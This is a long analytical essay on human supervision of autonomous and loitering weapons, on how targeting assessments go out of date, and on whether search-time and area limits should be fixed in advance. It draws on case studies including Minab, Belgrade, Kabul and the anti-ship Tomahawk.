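These figures are invented, and the ICRC's 2019 paper doesn't give a limit on how many weapons one person can supervise. The real number would vary a lot with the task, but any supervisor who needs a fixed amount of time per decision will run out of time if she has enough weapons to supervise. If the drones waited for her approval instead of striking by default, her army would lose a strike when she missed a picture, and the miss wouldn't put civilians at risk. But then she would be approving every target, and the drones would no longer be autonomous weapon systems.

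A supervisor may also trust the machine too much. The ICRC says that supervision is "not a panacea", partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output. In the example where 69% of matches were valid, suppose that the commander never vetoes a correct match. If she catches 80% of the wrong ones, 92% of the strikes she allows are against valid targets. If she usually defers to the drone and catches only 20%, the figure is 74%, close to the 69% with no supervisor. The two arrangements would look the same to an outside observer, since both have a trained person at a screen with a working veto button.

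Armed forces have long supervised weapons that fire by themselves, but mostly in easier conditions. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with such defensive systems in service or development, including guns that shoot down incoming missiles. They admit that the supervisor may be too slow to prevent a wrong engagement, though she can stop the system from firing again. She is also next to the weapon and can physically switch it off. The commander has neither advantage with a single-warhead drone several kilometres away. If its strike is a mistake, she can only recall the other drones.

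She can't do even that without a link. If jamming cuts it off at 7.10, her assessment starts going out of date again, and by 7.40 her last live picture is half an hour old. Being told that the link works 95% of the time wouldn't reassure her much, because an enemy is likely to jam the area around its own tanks, which is where the drone will strike.

An army has to decide in advance what its drone does when it loses contact. If the drone stops attacking, the enemy can disable it with a jammer. If it carries on, it is unsupervised just when it is close to a target. Scharre and Horowitz list the ability to operate without reliable communications among the advantages of autonomy. Supervision is therefore an awkward answer to concerns about these weapons, because an army with a reliable link would have less reason to use them.

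### How much of the argument survives

The ICRC treats sensor-based fuses the same way as timers. Having either one doesn't in itself fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions. Users also can't excuse a missing precaution by saying the weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene, if another weapon would have let them take that precaution.

Sensor checks still have value, since the ICRC itself wants attackers to keep their information up to date during an attack where feasible. The United States agrees that legal duties fall on people, not machines. But it says that merely activating a weapon might not count as an "attack", whereas the ICRC says the attack begins at activation. If the American reading is right, a sensor check at 7.40 could come before the attack begins. That wouldn't help the commander much, since she would still be out of contact at the time.

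The United States adds that a weapon able to pick out enemy forces entering an area might harm fewer civilians than a minefield or an artillery barrage, and that using it could be a precaution. That could well be true if those are the only alternatives, but the argument is weaker if the commander could send an aircraft whose pilot can see the area.

States also disagree about what control means. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Austria told the United States at talks in 2025 that existing law already links control to predictability, and cited the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. In practice, a supervisor who can't predict what a drone will do next may not realize that she should cancel the attack.

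The best remaining use for renewal is probably a conditional order. Suppose the commander tells the drone to attack only a tank that is at least 300 metres from any mapped building and has no people or other vehicles in view within 100 metres. She makes the legal and moral judgments at 6.00, and the drone checks the facts at 7.40. If the drone had applied this order correctly, it would not have attacked the tank among the villagers' cars. Armed forces already have simple versions of this; the United States, for example, describes a remotely operated gun mount with programmable no-fire zones.

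The order works because she has set the acceptable number of visible civilians at zero. If no civilians are near the tank, the strike is unlikely to be disproportionate, even if the tank has become less valuable since six. Elapsed time then matters much less for tanks in open fields, although it still matters if the sensor misses people, the crew tries to surrender, or the tanks leave and excavators take their place. If she allows some civilian deaths, she again relies on an old judgment of the tank's value.

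She can't write a similar order for unmarked trucks. The drone could check that nobody was standing near a truck, but not whether the people inside it were soldiers or a family. She might find out from a scout or an intercepted message, but she would then need a way to tell the drone.

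## What past strikes show about how assessments fail

Apart from the commander's district, which is invented, the documented failures come from strikes that people approved, nearly always against a target someone had chosen. These failures are therefore better evidence of how human judgments go wrong than of how weapons perform when they choose among targets.

In each case, the information was already some time old when a person approved the strike, and more time passed before the weapon hit. If the assessment was already false at approval, a faster weapon would not have helped. A limit on loiter time shortens only the period between approval and impact, so it can help only when the assessment was true at approval and became false before the weapon hit.

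### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media have put the toll as high as 182. A letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026) says that, if the reports are true, the strike was the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

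The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The fullest account comes from anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry, whom Bloomberg interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They said the school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces, and that the American targeting database still classified it as a Guard facility. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact. If the missile had been aimed at the base next door and missed, we could learn nothing from the strike about old information.

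The building's classification was probably right once. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* describes satellite images that show a single compound in 2013, and a fence and a separate school entrance by 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and play markings on the ground. The record therefore became wrong about ten years before the strike. The 2026 approval was already wrong when it was given, and the building's status didn't change while the missiles were in the air.

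Reports differ on how old the information was. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, reports CNN's finding that much of the data behind the war's opening targets, including the data on the Guard facility, was more than ten years old. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting staff used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. Both could be true, since a database entry and a photograph can have different ages. But a seven-year-old image would date from about 2019, after the wall and the painted playground appeared. If that figure is right, the image's age alone doesn't explain the mistake, and either the image didn't show the relevant details or somebody failed to recognize them.

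People had many chances to check the target again. One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and logged them, but in a system not connected to the main database. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found that anyone could have learned about the school online. The targeting system carried warnings that records were out of date, but according to CNN, senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". The Washington Post (2026) reported, citing two Israeli officials, that nobody had cross-checked the target with Israel's armed forces.

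According to the Los Angeles Times, some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the attack, also expected Maven to flag stale information. Maven is the Palantir system in which they assembled targets. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it. If staff believe that a system flags old records, they will take the absence of a flag as reassurance, even if the system doesn't check for them. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said that it had already caught some anomalies.

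American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the rush to finalize the list is part of the officials' explanation. That rush would excuse the failure to check only if checking was impractical. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare a record with a recent image and search for the site online, a thousand records would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour day for about 63 analysts. The half hour is a guess, and some sites would take much longer, but the work seems within the US military's means.

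CNN's sources said that staff updated records of mobile and higher-threat sites first, which left fixed sites largely unverified. That order took account of how fast targets can change, since a missile launcher can move in minutes and a building can't. But the chance that a record is wrong also depends on how long ago anyone checked it. If one military site in 1,000 turns into something civilian each year, and staff hold 1,000 records that are all ten years old, about ten of those records will be wrong. The chance that any of those 1,000 sites changes during a one-hour missile flight is about 1 in 9,000.

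The time of day also affected how many people died. The strike took place on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran, and Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) cites the provincial governor as giving the time as 10.45 in the morning. A legal analysis in Just Security (2026) puts the number of pupils present at between 170 and 264. The building would probably have been almost empty at night, even though the classification would have been just as wrong. Planners who believed the building was military had no reason to ask about school hours, so the old error about its status also made any estimate of who was inside unreliable.

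The Times of Israel's *UN mission* reports that the mission said the failure to update the databases and confirm the target went "beyond mere negligence", and found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would use, and the US government rejects the findings. The reported warnings would also matter under the reasonable-commander test, because a commander who had seen them would have to explain why relying on the record was still reasonable, while one who didn't know the record was old may have made an honest mistake.

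In mid-October 2026, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to withhold the inquiry's report until after the US elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. Several news organizations have independently reported that outdated data contributed to the strike, but accounts of who saw which warning still come mostly from unnamed sources.

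### The embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency about 300 metres away. People often attribute the bombing to an old map.

George Tenet, then director of the CIA, explained the mistake to Congress that July. CIA officers had the intended target's street address, but they estimated its location on the map by comparing house numbers on parallel streets. This method was too crude for aiming bombs, and it led them to the wrong building. Reviewers should then have discovered that the building was an embassy, but the embassy had moved there in 1996 and the databases they consulted didn't contain its new location.

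The identification was therefore wrong from the start, because the arms agency had never been in the building. Only the embassy entry, which was meant as a safeguard, was out of date, by about three years. The old entry would have done no harm if the officers had located the agency correctly. China never accepted that the bombing was an accident, but on the American account, a current entry would probably have let reviewers catch the error before the strike.

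As in Minab, some people had more accurate information. American diplomats had visited the new embassy, and an intelligence officer who doubted that the building was the arms agency said so before the strike. The person who approves a strike can be relying on an out-of-date assessment while a colleague in another office has the right answer.

This kind of error could also affect the commander's drone. Under her conditional order, the drone had to stay at least 300 metres from any mapped building. If the map is three years old, that rule won't protect a clinic that opened last year, even though the drone would check its distance from every mapped building perfectly, using positions less than a second old.

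### Eight hours of watching in Kabul

The American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows that fresh information is not enough to prevent a mistaken strike. Three days earlier, a bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and US forces expected another attack. Intelligence reports mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul. Drone crews followed a white Corolla for about eight hours and then destroyed it in a family courtyard.

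The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Los Angeles Times attributes the deaths to misidentification, as the US military did within three weeks of the strike. Analysts had thought the water containers Ahmadi loaded into the car might be explosives.

Before the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul, the US strike team watched the car on video that was only seconds old. They misjudged the driver in the morning, when he stopped at a place they associated with the Islamic State. Over eight hours of video, they interpreted everything he did on the assumption that he was an attacker. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who reviewed the strike, found confirmation bias and poor communication but no violation of the law.

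The identification of Ahmadi was wrong from the start, but the judgment about who would be near the car may have become wrong in the final minutes. Said reported that the video showed a child in the area about two minutes before the launch, though the child was easy to miss. Closer attention to those two minutes might have saved the children, but the crew would still not have known that Ahmadi was an aid worker.

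In February 2010, a drone crew watched three vehicles for hours in the Afghan province of Uruzgan and described the people in them as probable fighters. American helicopters then attacked, killing as many as 23 civilians. As in Kabul, continued observation didn't correct the observers' initial judgment.

### Civilians who arrived after launch

On 12 April 1999, an American aircraft fired a guided missile at a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. NATO regarded the bridge as part of a military supply route. A passenger train came onto the bridge while the missile was in flight. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, said the airman steering the missile by its camera saw the train less than a second before impact. At least ten people died.

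NATO's 1999 strike on the Grdelica railway bridge in Serbia is a clear example of an assessment that became wrong. The bridge was where the planners thought it was, and no train was on it when the crew launched the first missile, but a train reached the bridge before the missile hit. The crew then fired a second missile at the other end of the bridge, knowing that a train was there, and it also hit the train. A committee that reviewed the bombing campaign for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor was divided over whether the second shot was reckless, but it recommended no investigation.

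A shorter flight would have reduced the risk from the first missile but not removed it, since the train needed only seconds to reach the bridge. Checking the timetable might have helped more. Passenger trains are predictable, at least while the railway is running normally, so planners could have chosen a time when no train was due.

The Mosul strike of 17 March 2017 is harder to classify. An American aircraft dropped a single bomb on a building to kill two Islamic State snipers. The building collapsed, killing more than 100 civilians sheltering inside. The US investigation blamed much of the destruction on explosives that the Islamic State had put there, though some residents disputed this. It also found that cloud had prevented overhead video surveillance for two days before the strike. The families may have moved in during those two days, making an earlier judgment wrong, or they may have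 been there already and gone undetected before the clouds came.

| Strike | Age of the relevant information | What was wrong | When it became wrong | Chance to check again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minab, 2026 | Seven to more than ten years, by different reports | A former part of a base was a school | Years before approval | Many |
| Belgrade, 1999 | About three years, for the embassy's location | Officers located the wrong building | Wrong from the start | Several |
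| Mosul, 2017 | Two days without overhead video | Civilians were in the building | Unclear | Poor from the air |
| Kabul, 2021 | Seconds | An aid worker looked like an attacker; children were nearby | Identity from the start; presence perhaps in the last minutes | Hours for identity, about two minutes for the child |
| Grdelica, 1999 | The missile's flight time | A train reached the bridge | After launch | Under a second for the first missile, longer for the second |

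Old information clearly contributed to the strikes in Minab and Belgrade, but the main error in Kabul had nothing to do with the age of the information. The table can't show whether old information makes failure more likely, because it includes only strikes that went wrong. A comparison would also need strikes that went right and the age of the information behind them.

### What the reviews counted

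Larger reviews avoid relying on a few famous cases. Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties for the US military and later at the research organization CNA, has attributed to misidentification about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan. In the other main group of incidents, forces attacked a valid target without realizing that civilians were nearby. Much of the underlying material is classified, so outsiders can't re-sort the incidents themselves.

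In December 2021, The New York Times published its findings from more than 1,300 confidential Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties from the air war in Iraq and Syria, covering September 2014 to January 2018. In its records, the military listed misidentification as the cause in only 4% of the cases it accepted as credible. The reporter Azmat Khan and her colleagues visited nearly 100 strike sites and found that misidentification was a major factor in 17% of the incidents there, and that those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries.

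The gap between 4% and 17% partly reflects who investigated and which strikes they examined. An officer who reviews the original video may see the same ambiguous figures that misled the crew, while a reporter who visits the site can ask neighbours about who lived in the house. In a 2020 study of 228 US military investigations, Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute and the Center for Civilians in Conflict found that investigators had visited the site in only 16%.

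Lewis's figure of about half is higher still, but it comes from a different kind of war. In Afghanistan, soldiers often had to decide within seconds whether a driver at a checkpoint or a man with a shovel was a threat, while much of the bombing in Iraq and Syria hit buildings. The shares also depend on whether one counts incidents or casualties, because forces that misidentify a house full of civilians aim at the civilians and can kill many people in a single strike.

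None of these figures shows whether an assessment was wrong from the start or became wrong later. "Misidentification" covers the Kabul driver, who was never an attacker, but it could also cover a van that soldiers had borrowed and returned an hour before the strike. "Undetected civilians" covers both a family who had slept in a house all week and a cyclist who turned the corner after the pilot released the bomb. To tell these cases apart, investigators would have to record when each fact was last true, and the published categories don't require them to.

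In *Redefining Human Control*, a 2018 report for CNA, Lewis argued that people should exercise control throughout the targeting process instead of concentrating on the final decision to fire. His argument fits the Minab and Belgrade strikes well, because the mistake was already in the coordinates and a careful person at the launch button would have seen nothing wrong. Someone who holds the ICRC's view can accept this and still want limits on loiter time, since good control over the database would not have prevented the strike on the train.

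### No measured rate of failure

Investigators mostly learn about strikes that hurt someone and left a witness or a video. Suppose that out of 10,000 strikes, 500 rely on facts that have changed, but only ten of those harm civilians in a way that leads to an inquiry. The files will contain those ten cases and none of the other 490. Researchers can use the files to help explain how an outdated assessment leads to deaths, but not to estimate how often assessments go out of date.

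The existing files also provide little evidence about long searches, because most of the strikes in them hit soon after final approval. Under the earlier model of civilian arrivals, a rate of two relevant changes an hour gives a 98% chance of at least one change during a two-hour search, but only about a 3% chance during the single minute between a pilot's last check and the explosion. Late changes could therefore be a minor cause of past mistakes but a leading cause of mistakes by searching drones, even if civilians behaved the same way in both cases.

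There seems to be no published controlled measurement of how fast targeting assessments lose validity, for searching weapons or any others. Armed forces could measure this without firing anything. They could take several hundred real assessments and have a second team with fresh information judge the same places after ten minutes, one hour and six hours. A third team would repeat some of the original assessments immediately, using the original information, because two competent teams will sometimes disagree even when nothing has changed. Subtracting that disagreement from the later differences would give a rough estimate of how much the passage of time contributed.

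## What weapons built to search show about time and area

Since about 1980, armed forces have bought, deployed and retired weapons built to search for targets. Each time, somebody had to decide how long the weapon would search, over how large an area and for what. The strikes that investigators have studied provide little evidence about these weapons, but those decisions help to show whether searching for longer and over a larger area weakens the connection between what a person decided and what the weapon hit.

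### Two weapons that hunt radars

HARM and Harpy both attack enemy radars, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of time and area. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomy in weapons, lists HARM's range as over 90 km and its top speed as over 1,200 km/h. Dividing range by speed gives a rough estimate of four and a half minutes in the air. According to the book, Harpy can fly for more than two and a half hours and cover up to 500 km.

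The Harpy figure may be too low for the current version. The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, promises "extended loitering capability" in its brochure *HARPY* (2025) but does not give a number of hours. Palladyne AI, which markets the weapon, advertises missions of up to nine hours. Even at the lower figure, Harpy stays in the air more than thirty times as long as HARM.

Because HARM can't wait for a target, a pilot who fired it without knowing of a particular radar would probably waste it. But IAI advertises that customers can launch Harpy, which can search for longer, "without prior intelligence on the target's location". So the longer search does weaken the connection between the user's decision and a particular object.

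The user's judgment about a kind of object holds up better. An air-defence radar is a military objective by nature, and it can be detected when it transmits. If Harpy finds a radar its user didn't know about, she would probably still have judged it a lawful target, but she could not have judged what stood next to it. As an invented example, suppose that crews move each radar at random times, once every six hours on average. The chance that a given radar has left the site she knew about is about 1% after HARM's four and a half minutes, 34% after two and a half hours and 78% after nine hours. It may have moved to another field or to a site beside a block of flats.

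### A few seconds over a few acres

The American Sensor Fuzed Weapon searches for a much shorter time than either. An aircraft drops a canister, which releases ten smaller munitions on parachutes. Each munition throws out four spinning discs, called skeets, with downward-pointing laser and infrared sensors. When a skeet detects a vehicle, it fires a metal slug through the vehicle's roof. According to Scharre, the forty skeets cover several acres, or a few hundredths of a square kilometre, and each has a few seconds to search.

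Nobody chooses which tank each skeet hits, but the user has to know that a group of tanks is there. Very little can change during the search. At the arrival rate in the commander's farming district, the chance that an unseen civilian enters 0.04 km² within five seconds is about one in a million. But a short search doesn't protect a civilian lorry that was already in the column, because the skeets above it need only detect a vehicle.

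The ICRC counts sensor-fuzed munitions as autonomous weapons. Scharre thinks that the one that releases submunitions called skeets defies classification, and he compares it to a salvo of forty homing missiles fired at one tight cluster of targets. Either way, its user's judgment has to stay correct only from the last sighting of the tanks until the skeets fire.

That interval can be much longer than the search. CNAS (2021) describes ATACMS, an American missile designed to carry six tank-hunting submunitions up to 190 miles (about 300 km). If the flight took five minutes (an invented figure), a column driving at 40 km/h could be more than 3 km from where the user last saw it by the time the search began. A rule that limited only search time would not cover this delay.

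Mines have the opposite problem, because a land mine covers almost no ground but can wait for years. Scharre cites an estimate that more than 110 million land mines lay in 68 countries by the mid-1990s. The small area each mine covered did little to protect farmers who came back after the war. A stationary weapon can also cover a large area. The American CAPTOR, a mine moored to the seabed, released a torpedo with a published range of 8,000 yards, so it covered a circle of nearly 170 km², larger than the commander's whole district.

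### The anti-ship Tomahawk

In 1982 the US Navy put into service a version of its Tomahawk cruise missile that could search for Soviet warships and attack them without human control after launch. The Navy never fired it in combat and retired it in 1994. It is still the best-documented example of a user's judgment going out of date while a weapon searches.

The Navy wanted to hit ships far beyond the range of its own ships' sensors. According to *Outlaw Shark*, a history by Holland, a retired officer, a large warship's sensors reached about 30 nautical miles (56 km) and a submarine's about 10. The Navy's Harpoon missile covered its range of about 60 miles quickly enough that the target could not get far. Engineers first planned a range of 140 miles for the anti-ship Tomahawk, then raised it to more than 300, partly because Soviet missiles could reach 250. The longer flight gave the target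 more time to move, so the engineers had to add a search programme. In a test in December 1976, the missile flew 175 nautical miles towards a target ship and another 173 in a search pattern before finding it. At about 500 knots, the speed given in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute (1985), the whole flight would have lasted 42 minutes.

Searching also used fuel. According to Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2*, a naval history page that relies heavily on the historian Norman Friedman, the missile could fly 450 nautical miles but had an effective range of only about 250, because it needed the rest for its search pattern.

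The ship or submarine that would fire relied on others to spot the target first. Satellites, patrol aircraft and listening stations reported ships' positions to centres on shore, which passed them on to it. According to Naval Gazing, the Navy cut the delay from several hours in the early 1970s to usually less than an hour. In the exercise Holland describes, a submarine received some reports only six minutes after detection.

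The table below applies the expanding circle from the earlier model of a fleeing vehicle to an enemy ship. It assumes that the ship travels at 30 knots, that there is one neutral ship for every 500 km² of sea, and that both missiles fly at 500 knots. The enemy ship's speed and the traffic density are invented.

| Missile, distance and age of the report at launch | Time from sighting to arrival | Where the target could be | Neutral ships in that area |
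| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harpoon, 60 nautical miles, no delay | 7 minutes | 140 km² | 0.3 |
| Tomahawk, 250 nautical miles, no delay | 30 minutes | 2,400 km² | 5 |
| Tomahawk, 250 nautical miles, six minutes | 36 minutes | 3,500 km² | 7 |
| Tomahawk, 250 nautical miles, one hour | 90 minutes | 21,800 km² | 44 |

The Tomahawk flies about four times as far as the Harpoon, so the search area is about seventeen times as large even with no delay. But the hour before launch adds far more area than the flight does. According to an article on modern missiles by CIMSEC (2024), a maritime security organization, a warship that moves about 15 miles during a missile's flight has probably stayed within the span of a single seeker's search. The warship in the table would move that far in half an hour. CIMSEC thinks a warship's movement generally matters more over the broader timeframe of an attack than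 between launch and impact, though it treats the Tomahawk's long flights as an exception.

A Tomahawk that attacked the first ship it detected might hit a merchant ship. It had a receiver to detect the target's type of radar, but this helped only if the target was transmitting. Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who trained on the missile in the 1980s, told Scharre that it could not accurately distinguish enemy ships from merchant ships in its path.

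Naval Gazing reports that in one simulation from that decade, 17 of 139 missiles hit the intended ship, 53 hit other enemy ships and eight hit neutral ships. The other 61 apparently hit nothing. The Navy had wanted 90% to hit the intended ship, and only 12% did. Yet 70 of the 78 missiles that hit a ship hit an enemy one, which is also about 90%. Most of the hits therefore matched the user's decision if it was to sink Soviet warships in that stretch of sea, but few did if it was to sink a particular cruiser. The eight hits on neutral ships were failures in either case, and their number must have depended on how much neutral traffic the simulation contained, which Naval Gazing doesn't give.

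Naval officers discussed the problem openly at the time. In the 1985 U.S. Naval Institute article, Commander Cuccias asked whether the Navy had spent millions on a missile it could not use at sea, because nobody would know what friendly or neutral ships were near the target. He listed "other shipping shouldn't be there" among the evasive answers he had heard. He recalled that during the Second World War a US Coast Guard cutter strayed within six miles of the fight with the German battleship Bismarck. British gunners took it for an escort and aimed at it, but identified it at the last moment. With a Tomahawk, nobody would have been watching at the end of the flight to catch such a mistake. Cuccias proposed sending an uncrewed aircraft to find and identify the target before launch, then having an aircraft or ship guide the missile on the way. He admitted that even this would fail if the search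 area held a hundred ships.

### Why the Navy gave it up

McGrath called the missile "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". He doubted that the picture at launch would still be accurate when the missile arrived. Commanders might have accepted the risk to merchant ships in an all-out war with the Soviet Navy, but in anything less they were unlikely to get approval to fire. He also worried about losing missiles that found no target, because he didn't have many and might have to fight again the next day.

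These are good reasons not to fire the missile, but the Navy had kept it for twelve years despite them, so they don't explain why it was retired when it was. The end of the Cold War explains the timing better. According to Naval Gazing, the Navy then quickly retired the anti-ship missiles and converted them to attack land targets. The land-attack version had just done well in the 1991 Gulf War, where 282 of the 297 missiles the Navy launched made the transition to flight, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

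Rivalry within the Navy may also have contributed to the withdrawal of the anti-ship Tomahawk. Engel, in *The Politics of Naval Innovation*, says the admirals who ran carrier aviation opposed the missile because it threatened the mission of their aircraft. An article for the Naval Submarine League says various factions also resisted using surveillance satellites to find the missile's targets, for reasons related to their own programmes. But Engel covers the missile's development, mostly in the 1970s, so his account better explains why it had few supporters than why the Navy withdrew it.

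The end of the Cold War probably made the targeting problem decisive. Once war with the Soviet Navy became unlikely, the missile lost most of its targets, and commanders were unlikely to face the one situation in which they might have tolerated the danger to merchant ships.

The Navy still wanted to hit ships at long range. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, describes a planned upgrade that would let later Tomahawks, which operators can redirect in flight, attack ships again. McGrath told Scharre that he most wanted a future weapon to have a datalink, rather than more autonomy. So the Navy's experience is stronger evidence against long searches that nobody can correct than against long flights.

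| Weapon | Time active | Area | Target | What the user knows at launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor Fuzed Weapon | Seconds of searching | Several acres | Vehicles | A group of tanks is at this spot |
| HARM | About 4.5 minutes | One radar's location | Radars | Which radar to attack |
| Anti-ship Tomahawk | About 42 minutes in the 1976 test | Thousands of km², by the estimate above | Warships | Where a ship was, minutes or an hour ago |
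| Harpy | 2.5 to 9 hours, by different accounts | Up to 500 km of flight, on the shorter time | Radars | Radars may be in this region |
| Land mine | Years | The spot where it lies | Whoever or whatever sets it off | Enemies may pass here |

From HARM downwards in the table, the user knows less and less about the particular object the weapon will hit, but the danger to civilians doesn't rise in the same order. Harpy searches for longer than the Tomahawk did, but an enemy radar's signal distinguishes it from civilian objects better than the Tomahawk's sensors could distinguish a warship from a merchant ship. The kind of target seems to matter at least as much as how long the weapon searches.

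### How armed forces use these weapons now

According to the ICRC, armed forces currently use most autonomous weapons, with the exception of mines, against military objects, away from civilians and under supervision. Many of these weapons also stay in one place. The ICRC warns that swarms, artificial intelligence in targeting, and "offensive" weapons such as loitering munitions could erode these limits.

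Recent sources partly confirm the ICRC's description. In ChinaTalk's 2026 interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the speaker says that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. The speaker's typical example, a ship's gun that an operator switches to automatic when too many missiles are coming in, fits the description well.

Some newer loitering weapons search for more than radars. IAI's *Mini HARPY* (2025) advertises a 50-kilogram weapon with an hour's endurance and a range of 100 km. The weapon adds a camera and an infrared sensor to the radar seeker and offers automatic search and attack against fixed and moving targets "of all types". It can therefore attack objects that don't transmit, which lack the signal that makes radars easy to distinguish. The brochure offers a "man in the loop" to avoid harming civilians, but IAI also lists a fully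 autonomous mode. The brochure shows what a customer could do with the weapon, but outsiders can't easily tell which mode operators use in a given strike.

According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the American think tank CSIS, nobody has yet fielded true "end-to-end" autonomy, and Russia's V2U drone has come closest. CSIS uses the term for a drone that can take a goal, plan its own route, navigate without satellites, find and identify a target and choose how to strike it. Harpy has been an autonomous weapon system for decades without doing all of that. CSIS also says that software for recognizing targets is already routine in Ukraine.

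Human supervision may be the limit under the most pressure. Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that the United States needs weapons that can complete missions without human control where jamming makes communication impossible. The ICRC's account probably still fits most autonomous weapons now in service, since so many are defensive guns and missiles. It fits a mobile weapon like Mini Harpy only if the buyer chooses to supervise it and keep it away from civilians.

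### Law, reliability or cost

The ICRC sees these limits as evidence that armed forces already restrict autonomous weapons in ways that help them follow the law. That may be true of barriers that keep civilians out, but the history of searching weapons only modestly supports the idea, because engineers could have set the same limits for purely practical reasons. HARM's flight is short because the missile is fast and its range is limited. A skeet has only a few seconds in the air. A defensive gun stays with its ship because it protects the ship.

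With the Tomahawk, there is direct evidence that reliability and cost were motives, because McGrath gave both as reasons. He didn't mention the law, although legal worries could have been part of why commanders expected no approval to fire near merchant ships. These motives are hard to separate, because a missile that can't tell a freighter from a cruiser is unreliable, and firing it into busy shipping lanes would probably also be unlawful. Even a navy that didn't care about the law would have had a reason to limit the search. Nyland (1979), in *Air-launched missile attacks on ships*, a RAND Corporation study, modelled attacks in which the attacker was unsure which ship was which, and found that this confusion limited modern weapons more than the ships' defences did.

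Land mines are the best test of whether the law leads armies to limit how long a weapon stays active, because armies had little reason to worry about wasting one. They left mines active for years among civilians, although the rule of distinction already applied. Governments agreed to ban anti-personnel mines only in 1997, after the mines had killed thousands of civilians. Despite their general duties under the law of war, armies often didn't limit how long a weapon stayed active when neither cost nor reliability gave them a reason to.

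If existing limits have depended largely on cost, they could weaken as weapons become cheaper. Scharre notes that a modern missile can cost more than a million dollars, while a reusable drone that finds nothing can fly home and search again the next day. A commander with one expensive missile wants to know there is a tank in the district before she launches it. She could send out fifty cheap drones on a guess and lose little if most found nothing, but the people living there would face fifty searches instead of one.

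## Whether limits on time and area should be fixed in advance

If cheap drones remove the practical reasons for keeping a search short, any limit will have to come from law. The law could set a fixed cap, in minutes or square kilometres, that applies to every user. It could instead set a mission limit, which requires the commander to choose her own end time and boundary before each launch. Or it could impose a duty to stop, which sets no figures but requires her to end the search once her assessment no longer holds.

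A cap depends on what diplomats can foresee years ahead, while a mission limit depends on what the commander can foresee before the mission. A duty to stop when circumstances change requires much less foresight, but it works only if someone notices the change.

### One town and one stretch of sea

Suppose the commander sends her drone after tanks in the market town, which covers one square kilometre. The streets stay nearly empty until the market opens at seven, and then about sixty civilians an hour arrive unseen. Suppose also that a submarine captain launches a weapon that reliably recognizes warships. It will search 10,000 square kilometres of open sea for two hours, and that area contains about one civilian vessel.

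A cap fixed in advance can be too loose for one launch time and too strict for another. Suppose the cap is thirty minutes and ten square kilometres (both figures are invented). If the commander launches at seven, the drone may search the whole town until 7.30, and there will be about thirty unseen arrivals in that time. If she launches at six, she has to stop at 6.30, although the streets will stay quiet until seven.

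At sea, a cap of ten square kilometres makes the weapon useless, because a warship travelling at 30 knots crosses a square of that area, about 3.2 km on each side, in under four minutes. Yet the captain's two-hour search would endanger hardly anyone, because civilian vessels there are rarely close to a warship.

Lawmakers could raise the cap to suit the navy, but a cap of two hours and 10,000 km² would also permit the commander's original search of the farming district, which covered a hundredth of that area. Separate caps for towns, farmland and the high seas would help, but the town would still have the same cap at six as at seven.

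One advantage of a cap is that it doesn't rely on the judgment of someone in a hurry. Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings before the Minab strike, but a timer inside the weapon is harder to bypass. An inspector can also test a timer, whereas it takes an inquiry to find out whether a commander's forecast was reasonable.

But the commander could easily get around a cap on loiter time by releasing four drones one after another, each for thirty minutes, and relying on the same 5.30 photographs for all of them. No drone would break the cap, but the last would still be searching at eight. To prevent this, the law would have to limit the age of the information as well as the length of the search.

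A mission limit suits both missions better. The commander can end her search at 6.45, and the captain can keep the full two hours. But if the market opens at 6.30 because it's a feast day, and nobody on the commander's staff knows this, her limit is fifteen minutes too long. She could also be too cautious. If she ends the search at 6.10 because she fears an inquiry, and shells the tanks with artillery instead, the shorter search may do more harm than the longer one would have.

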